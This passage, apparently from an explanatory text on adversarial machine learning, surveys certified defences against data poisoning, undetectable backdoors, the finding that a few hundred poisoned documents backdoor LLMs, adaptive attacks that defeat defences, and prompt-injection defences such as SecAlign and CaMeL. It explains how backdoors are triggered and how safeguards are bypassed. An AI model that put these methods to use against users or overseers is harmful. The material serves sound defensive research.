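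2. The designer trains a separate model on each part.
3. To classify a new input, every model votes, and the class with the most votes wins.

The rule that assigns each example to a part must depend only on the example itself. If it used the example's position in a list, an attacker who inserted one example at the top would move all the others into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, or votes could change for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers used in training.

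If the attacker inserts or removes one example, he changes one part, and so at most one model's vote. The worst he can do with that vote is to switch it from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by 2. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the number of insertions and removals that can't change the answer is therefore, leaving ties aside:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

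The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 250 models give 150 votes to "stop sign" and 60 to "speed limit", with the rest spread over other classes. The lead is 90, so inserting or removing 45 examples could at worst produce a tie at 105 votes each. The method settles ties in favour of the class with the lower class number. If that is "stop sign", the certificate covers 45 inserted or removed examples, but if it is "speed limit", the certificate covers only 44.

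Altering an example counts as two changes because it removes the old version and inserts a new one, possibly in a different part. The 45 changes therefore cover only 22 altered examples.

The designer can use this certificate without clean data, by counting the votes of models that may already be poisoned. If the leading answer is ahead by 90 votes, undoing any 45 insertions or removals would not change it. So if the attacker made at most 45 such changes, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

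The certificate holds against a white-box attacker, who can use his knowledge of the rule to aim each of his examples at a different part. The calculation already assumes that he does this and that a single example is enough to take over a model. It makes no assumption about what the poisoned examples look like, so crowding them together or hiding them from a filter does not help him.

Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The table gives the results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The last column shows how many insertions or removals the vote could withstand while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly with a certificate.

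| Images | Parts | Average images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
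| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

More parts mean more votes and so a larger possible lead, but they also make each model worse. On MNIST, a model trained on just twenty digits is right half the time, and the majority vote of 3,000 such models is still accurate. On CIFAR-10, using 250 parts instead of 50 lowers both the accuracy and the certificate. Even with 50 parts, the vote is right only 70% of the time and withstands 9 changes to the 50,000 training examples. An ordinary network trained on all the images is right about 95% of the time.

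A narrower threat model allows much better results. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided up. Levine and Feizi first trained a network to extract useful features from the unlabelled images, then trained a simple classifier on each part. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right on 89.0% of CIFAR-10 images and withstood 392 changed labels, compared with 175 for the previous best method. The guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker can also add images, because they could corrupt the features that every model uses.

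*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method to give larger certificates. Another variant, bagging, trains each model on a random sample of the data, and its guarantees hold only with a certain probability.

There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the amount of poison that any learning method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, both partition methods come within a constant factor of this limit, provided they use the learner that needs the least data. A constant factor can still be large in practice, but the result suggests that designers should look for models that learn from fewer examples. The experiment with unlabelled images also supports this approach.

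### Backdoors and tests on clean data

Tests on clean data miss a backdoor because they don't include the trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign. Searching for the trigger is also difficult because the designer doesn't know whether it is a sticker, a rare phrase or a pattern spread over the whole image.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that partition voting defends against backdoors as well as ordinary poisoning. The certificate applies to any input, including one with a trigger. If models trained on clean data would recognize a stop sign with a sticker on it by a wide margin of votes, a few poisoned examples can't change the result. The certificate doesn't protect against a sticker that would fool the models even without poisoning, which is an evasion attack.

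An attacker who trains the model himself is harder to stop. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. It could then charge the bank's customers for telling them which digits of the requested amount to change.

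Their first theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient test can tell from the honest one by sending inputs and looking at the answers.

The proof uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the secret key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature. Even someone who has seen many inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make a new one. However, someone who examined the model's code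 might notice that it checks signatures.

The second theorem removes that weakness for one learning method, Random Fourier Features, which draws the weights of a network's single hidden layer at random and trains only the final linear layer. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Under this assumption, the trainer can plant a backdoor for any data distribution that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect, even given the training data and every weight of the network.

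The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. He draws the hidden weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction, which serves as the key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the answer. This backdoor is easier for others to copy, because anyone who sees an input both with and without the key added can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

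The theorem rules out a general test that could clear any model from an untrusted trainer. It doesn't show that backdoors in today's deep networks are undetectable, because designers train all the layers of those networks, and it is an open question whether a backdoor of this type would survive that. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who can only poison data. Goldwasser and colleagues think such an attacker would probably leave detectable traces, because existing statistical methods can find some kinds of poison.

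Undetectable backdoors also limit certificates against evasion. Every input to a backdoored model has an adversarial example close by, so a correct certifier can't certify any input. If an efficient certifier could certify inputs to the honest model, it could be used to distinguish the two models, which is impossible when the backdoor is undetectable. So if a learning method has an undetectable backdoor, no efficient certifier can certify its honest models either, at least at distances as large as the trigger. Methods that do produce certificates, such as networks with a small Lipschitz constant, can't have a hidden backdoor of that kind within the certified radius.

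A bank could ask for proof that the company ran the agreed training program, but it would also have to supply the random numbers itself or verify where they came from. Further training on the bank's own data may not help. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Randomised smoothing removes any backdoor whose trigger is small compared with the noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

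### A nearly constant number of documents

Language models learn from text that companies collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Larger models need more text. A common rule is 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters would train on 260 billion tokens.

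Researchers used to measure an attacker's capability by the share of the training text he controlled. Earlier work on poisoning pretraining data, for example, assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On this view, poisoning becomes harder as models grow, because larger models are trained on more text.

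Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

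The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, and by the end of training the rise was over 200 in all the models. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

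Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, to obey harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required.

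A likely explanation is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so no clean example counters what the model learns from the poisoned ones. In other kinds of poisoning, clean data dilutes the poison's effect. In the one-feature spam filter, a poisoned email of value $x$ adds $x/8$ to the threshold when there are three legitimate emails, but only about $x/6{,}000$ when there are 3,000. The percentage of data that is poisoned is a reasonable measure of that attacker's strength, but it understates the strength of a backdoor attacker, and the error grows with the data set. A threat model for backdoors should state the number of examples the attacker can insert.

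Souly and colleagues chose the very simple gibberish task because they could measure it during pretraining. A gibberish backdoor would let an attacker disrupt a product, but not make it leak data or write insecure code. More complicated behaviour may need more poisoned documents. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Companies also filter their training text, and documents that end in hundreds of random tokens should be easy to spot.

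Even so, one person could write and publish 250 documents. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining collection. That is far more than the gibberish attack requires.

The guarantee from partition voting is stated as a number of examples, but using the method here would require much smaller models. To withstand 250 inserted documents, the winning answer needs a lead of at least 500 votes, so the designer would have to train at least 500 models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, which is 500 times smaller than the model the designer wanted to protect.

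## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Partition voting comes with a proof, but most defences have only test results to support them. A successful attack proves that a defence has a weakness, because anyone can check the adversarial example it produces, but an attack may fail only because it was too weak.

Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. RobustBench lists both for one CIFAR-10 network trained for provable guarantees. At a budget of 8/255, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its robustness is unresolved on only 40 of the 10,000 test images. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

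### Gradient masking

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, describe gradient masking and similar effects as the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness. The standard example is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016. A network's last layer gives each class a score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

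$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The designer then:

1. trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100;
2. trains a second network at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels;
3. lowers the temperature to 1 when the second network goes into use.

Suppose there are two classes, and the second network gives the correct class a probability of 99% at $T = 100$. Its two scores must then differ by $100 \times \ln 99 \approx 460$. At $T = 1$, the wrong class gets a probability of about $10^{-200}$. This is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores 0 for the wrong class and 1 for the correct one. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to each score is $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. Both gradients are now exactly zero,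 so they give gradient descent no direction.

Lowering the temperature doesn't change which score is highest, so the same inputs fool the network as before. An attacker can find them by using the scores instead of the probabilities. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) made this change in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, and robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%. According to Biggio's 2025 lecture, two groups had already broken the defence in 2017: Papernot and colleagues themselves, with a smoother surrogate model, and Carlini and Wagner, with maximum-confidence attacks.

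Non-differentiable steps also mask gradients. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying the image. Raising a pixel from 121 to 122 has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but raising it to 126 changes the rounded value from 120 to 130. Attackers overcome this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence to get the model's output, but compute the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. Rounded values are close to the originals, so this gradient is usually accurate enough to guide the attack.

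Randomness is another common cause. If a defence shifts or rotates each image at random, the gradient for one draw may be useless for the next. The attacker can average it over $m$ draws, where $t_j$ is the random change in draw $j$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x\, \ell\big(f(t_j(x)), y\big)$$

Researchers call this expectation over transformation. It doesn't require the attacker to predict the random numbers, only to know how the defence draws them.

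### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence it faces. In *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly by finding the step that blocked the gradient and replacing, averaging or rewriting it. Carlini and colleagues later gave the number of defences broken as eight.

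Guidelines for testing defences appeared in 2019, but they didn't solve the problem. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen of the more recent defences they examined, although many of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single technique worked on all of them. The researchers studied each defence to find out why earlier attacks had failed, then chose a loss that accounted for every important component. Sometimes a small change to an earlier attack was enough. One ensemble, for example, had been tested with only ten steps of PGD, and a hundred steps broke it.

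Designers can also test a defence poorly by leaving one of its components out of the attack. One team proposed compressing each image as a JPEG before classifying it, to remove small perturbations. Because compression isn't differentiable, the team attacked the network without it and then tried the resulting images on the full system. This method doesn't search for changes that survive compression.

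### AutoAttack

To make tests stronger and easier to compare, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- Two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One uses the usual cross-entropy loss and the other uses a loss called DLR.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
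- Square, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", logits being the scores before softmax. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the attacker tries to raise:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the large scores that distillation produces don't weaken this attack.

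In an example from RobustBench's documentation, a model's accuracy on 50 images was 58% under ordinary PGD and 54% under APGD, a better attack. The difference can be far larger for defences that mask gradients. Pintor and colleagues re-tested seven defences with the designers' original attack, with both versions of APGD, and with an attack they had repaired for each defence. The table shows the remaining accuracy on 100 test images.

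| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its detectors) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
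| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

At least one version of APGD came close to the repaired attack on four of the seven defences. Neither version came close on the other three, which involve randomness, non-differentiable steps or a very uneven loss. In k-winners-take-all, for example, each layer keeps only its largest values, and a tiny change to the input can alter which ones it keeps. The repaired attack averaged the loss over 2,000 nearby points to smooth out the resulting jumps.

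DLR defeats distillation but did badly against Deep Neural Rejection. That defence uses RBF SVMs, which give almost equal scores to inputs far from the training data, so DLR's denominator is close to zero for those inputs.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Pintor and colleagues looked for ways to recognise a faulty attack without first having a better one. They defined six indicators, each with a suggested repair:

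| Problem | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | It is zero, or computing it gives an error | Use BPDA or avoid the unstable calculation |
| The gradient is unreliable | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random draws |
| The program discards a success | An earlier step fooled the model, but the final one doesn't | Return the best result found |
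| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | Its images fool the surrogate but not the real system | Attack the whole system |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Use a different loss |

The designer checks for the first two signs on a few inputs before running the attack, since either problem would make a full run pointless. After the run, he checks for the others, makes the necessary repairs and repeats the attack on the affected inputs.

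The third problem was a largely unnoticed programming error. The PGD programs in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image they tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Against the random input transformations, the original attack discarded successes on 33% of the test images.

The last indicator is harder to interpret because its warning doesn't show how many more images a better attack would break within the normal budget. Pintor and colleagues used APGD to test six recently published models, five of them from RobustBench or its sources. The indicator gave a warning for all six, and the researchers called the evaluations unreliable. But RobustBench still lists two of these models, from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* and *MMA Training*, at the robust accuracies AutoAttack measured, 59.53% and 41.44%, and no attack on the leaderboard has lowered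 either figure.

An evaluation that raises no warnings doesn't prove that a defence is secure. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### The MeanSparse correction

MeanSparse adds an operator to a network that already has adversarial training. For each of the network's internal features, the operator replaces values close to the feature's average $\mu$ with the average itself:

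$$h(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \tau \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The defence is meant to remove small variations that matter little for classification but that an attacker can use. Suppose that $\mu = 2$ and $\tau = 0.5$. Values of 2.3 and 2.4 both become 2, so the gradient there is zero, while a value of 2.6 is unchanged. An attacker can therefore still affect the output by pushing the feature far enough, but he can't tell this from the zero gradient.

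On RobustBench, MeanSparse appeared to improve the leading network until APGD with BPDA, which treats the operator as if it passed every value through unchanged, brought the score below that of the original network. The same happened with the other networks to which MeanSparse was added, including one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard:

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
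|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

AutoAttack includes Square, which needs no gradient, but it still overestimated the robustness of all three modified networks. Square uses random search, which is much less efficient than following a useful gradient, so it can fail on images where APGD succeeds once BPDA restores the gradient.

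The corrected scores remove the evidence that MeanSparse helps. They are weaker evidence that it does harm, because all the figures are upper bounds and the modified networks were tested with an additional attack. For the leading network, the final difference is 0.61 points, or 61 test images.

Stable Neural ODE, another addition to a trained network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its score fell to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%, after RobustBench added adversarial images computed on the original network. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) also found signs of gradient masking in this defence, because attacks that don't use gradients did better than AutoAttack.

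A thresholding step doesn't always produce a false result. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) presents a defence that uses soft thresholding, a related operation. Its designers ran BPDA against it and found that its robustness remained stable. They also compared the computed gradient with an estimate made by changing the input slightly and measuring the effect on the output.

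### A procedure for designers

A designer can avoid most of these mistakes by testing in the following order:

1. **State the threat model.** Give the manipulation set, what counts as a success for the attacker, and any secret he doesn't have, such as random numbers drawn after he chooses his input. Say whether rejecting an altered input counts as a failure.
2. **Publish the defence.** Include working code, trained parameters and instructions. Carlini and colleagues collected 211 papers on varied defences with public code, but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions.
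3. **Attack every component together.** Put detectors into the attacker's loss, approximate non-differentiable steps and average over randomness. If the defence is an addition to an existing model, also attack that model without the addition and try the resulting images on the full system.
4. **Increase the attack's strength.** Add steps and random starting points until accuracy stops falling. Then raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.
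5. **Invite outside attempts.** Someone who didn't build the defence may see a weakness that its designer has overlooked, and has less reason to stop when an attack fails.

In the fourth step, accuracy has to reach zero because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on ballot classifiers, one iterative attack failed this check. It left a network with 16% accuracy even when it could change every pixel to any value. Gradient masking had stopped the attack, so its results under tighter limits were unreliable too.

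The designer can make two other quick checks. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as much damage as one that takes a single large step, and a white-box attack should do at least as much as a black-box one. If either does less, the gradient is probably misleading. An attack that passes all these checks may still be weak within the perturbation limit that matters, because adversarial examples are much easier to find when there is no limit.

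The number of test inputs also matters. With 100 images, a measured accuracy of 50% could be about ten points too high or too low by chance. A sample of this size is enough to expose a defence whose accuracy falls from 95% to 1%, but not to rank two defences whose accuracies differ by one point.

### Comparing defences that need different attacks

A standard attack is the same for every defence, so it may miss a weakness specific to one of them. An adaptive attack is more likely to find that weakness, but its success also depends on the skill and effort of the people who designed it. If one team spends a day attacking a defence and another spends a month, their results aren't directly comparable.

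RobustBench combines the two approaches. Its standard leaderboard accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, make predictions without randomness and don't run an optimisation loop for each prediction. These rules exclude many defences that AutoAttack would test poorly, but they also exclude randomised smoothing, which can provide certificates. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and shows the lowest accuracy found beside the AutoAttack score. It flags a result as potentially unreliable if the model's accuracy is lower under Square than under the gradient attacks.

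Choosing a standard attack is difficult because researchers who publish a new attack tend to claim that it beats all the others. AttackBench (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient attacks under the same conditions. Biggio says in his lecture that the team tested more than 100 implementations in about 1,000 configurations and measured how effective each was and how much computation it needed. The results can help a designer choose a good starting point, but a high-ranking attack may still fail against a defence with a component it wasn't built to handle.

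*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows how much the choice of attack can matter when the attacker changes only a few pixels. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models, two published attacks left between 1.8 and 5.8 times as many images unbroken as an ensemble of attacks did. If the ensemble left 10% unbroken, a designer who used one of the weaker attacks would report between 18% and 58%. The paper proposes using the gradient to suggest changes but keeping a change only if it improves the attacker's loss, so that the attack rejects bad changes suggested by a misleading gradient.

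If software could devise adaptive attacks, designers could give every defence the same amount of scrutiny. Carlini and colleagues tested this with language-model agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs it and uses the results to decide what to do next. They assembled 51 implementations of published defences and had the agents work through four steps:

1. run the defended model on an image;
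2. make the whole calculation differentiable;
3. carry out a single-step gradient attack;
4. extend it to many steps.

The best agent on these defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first step for 31 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Its attacks succeeded against those 11 defences, or about 21%, meaning that they reduced accuracy to less than half its clean value. When the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right repair. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

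The agents did much better on 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, of which the best agent broke 18. Understanding and running untidy research code was therefore a large part of the difficulty. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer agents may do considerably better. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack in their benchmark doesn't definitively break the published defence, because they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings for it.

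In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved algorithms for attacking language models by repeatedly proposing, testing and revising them. Their best algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though the agents did significantly worse without access to those methods. The paper argues that every new defence should face at least this kind of automated search. A person may still break a defence that survives it, since *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that human experts routinely break language-model defences that existing automated attacks can't.

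## Language models and the limits of training alone

Methods developed to protect image models from white-box attackers don't transfer directly to language models, because text consists of discrete tokens. An attacker can make a pixel slightly lighter but can't change a token like "bank" by a small amount, so he can't alter text in small gradient steps.

Text also has no agreed manipulation set. A limit on the number of edited words still allows a single edit that reverses the meaning, as noted for text certificates, and it excludes a complete rewording that keeps the meaning. It can even be unclear whether the original request is forbidden. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief.

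Language models also receive instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. When a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, the model may obey a sentence in the email that is worded as an instruction. Obeying instructions found in retrieved data is called prompt injection. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user himself tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, traced prompt injection to the lack of separation between instructions and data. NIST calls injection through outside data "indirect" and also counts "direct" injection, where the attacker types the commands himself.

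SQL injection has a similar cause, but database software can receive the text of a web form separately from the command and never run it as code. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for this difference. A language model has no built-in mechanism to enforce this boundary, so designers first tried to teach the model to keep instructions and data separate.

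### Adversarial training on embeddings

Adversarial training needs a new attack for every training example, and finding each one takes a lot of computation when the input is text. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, one widely used search takes 256,000 model queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find one 20-token string.

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid this search by attacking the model's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers into which the model's first layer turns a token. The designer can change these numbers as smoothly as the colour values of an image. The training data consist of harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and ordinary conversations. Training works like this:

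1. Look up the embeddings $e(x)$ of a harmful request $x$.
2. Take several gradient steps to find a change $\delta^\star$, within a budget, that makes the harmful answer $y^-$ more likely.
3. Update the weights so that, with this change in place, the refusal $y^+$ becomes more likely and $y^-$ less likely.
4. Train on an ordinary request $x_u$ with its answer $y_u$, without an attack, so that the model stays useful.

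Leaving out the constants that balance the terms, the objective is:

$$\min_w\; -\log p_w(y^+ \mid e(x)+\delta^\star) + \log p_w(y^- \mid e(x)+\delta^\star) - \log p_w(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The researchers trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The models became much more resistant to three automated attacks that use real text, although their training had included no adversarial text, and they lost little on standard tests of knowledge. But a model trained this way may also refuse harmless requests that are phrased like harmful ones, and those multiple-choice tests don't measure that.

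The manipulation set is a ball around each token's embedding. If the budget is small, this ball usually contains no other token, so the attacks in training usually use inputs that nobody could type. The experiments found that the training also protects against real prompts, but this doesn't follow from the objective.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Embedding attacks address harmful requests. The designer has a clearer goal for prompt injection, because the model should usually ignore instructions inside the data, whatever their content.

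StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues published in 2024, combines a change of format with training. A program in front of the model puts the user's instruction and the data into separate fields, marked by reserved tokens, and deletes any such tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The model must then learn to respect the fields:

1. The designer starts from Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers, some of which come with a piece of data to work on.
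2. In some of the examples that have data, he inserts an instruction taken from another example.
3. He trains the model to answer the original instruction as if nothing had been inserted.

The objective is the ordinary one for language models, which raises the probability of the desired answer. SecAlign, by an overlapping team, also gives the model the answer it should avoid. Each training example has an input $x$ containing an injected instruction, a desired answer $y_w$ to the user's instruction and an undesired answer $y_l$ to the injected one. A program can build these examples without human labelling. Training then uses direct preference optimisation:

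$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_w(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_w(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the desired answer and halves that of the undesired one, then with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.22. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the ratios widens, so training favors making the undesired answer extremely unlikely. StruQ lowers the probability of the undesired answer only indirectly.

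On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the most successful attack the designers tried worked 45% of the time against StruQ and 8% against SecAlign. StruQ lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general usefulness, by about 4.5 points, while SecAlign left it almost unchanged.

Meta SecAlign (2025) applies an improved training method to larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and publishes the weights. It adds a separate role for untrusted data to the chat format, varies where the injected instruction appears, and trains on answers that the original model wrote, so that the model's style changes less. The designers found that the protection carried over to tool calling and web browsing, although the training data were general instructions. They reported that the model was about as useful as a commercial model with a similar defence.

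*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that adaptive attacks could bypass twelve published defences, including StruQ and Meta SecAlign. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

In late 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found the same for agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tested 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements. Adaptive attacks succeeded on average in 91.87% and 91.99% of cases respectively, counting only those in which the agent completed the attacker's final aim. The attacker knew how each defence worked but not its parameters, and could query the defended agent for at most ten rounds, so it had less information than a white-box attacker would.

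The defences in the web tests detected suspicious content, checked each proposed action or warned the agent in its prompt. All relied on a model or classifier to recognise an attack, so an attacker who misled it could bypass the defence.

### Limiting what injected text can do

A designer can instead assume that injected text will fool the model, and restrict what happens next. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called CaMeL, which combines two language models with an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code line by line.

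Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting", and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and a list of available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, extracts an address and a file name, fetches the file and sends it.
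2. The interpreter runs the program. When it needs to extract something from text, it calls the quarantined model, which sees the notes but has no tools. That model can only return a value of the type the program asked for, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
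4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. One policy might allow a document to go only to people who already have access to it. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter stops it or asks the user.

An attacker who can write in the meeting notes may still trick the quarantined model into returning his own address. He can't add a step that deletes files, because the program already exists and the model that wrote it never sees his text. If the program contains a conditional, his text may influence which branch runs, but the privileged model wrote both branches. When the interpreter is about to send the document to the attacker's address, it finds that the address came from the notes and that its owner has no right to the file.

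The designers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and typically used almost three times as many tokens. Some tasks don't suit the design. If the user says "do whatever David's email asks", the plan depends on untrusted text, which the design withholds from the privileged model. Web agents often have this problem because they usually have to read a page to decide what to click next.

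CaMeL's guarantee limits the actions that can follow from any possible text in the notes. Unlike the certificates for image classifiers, it does not cover what either model will output. The designer can also replace both language models without a new proof, whereas a certificate applies to only one set of weights.

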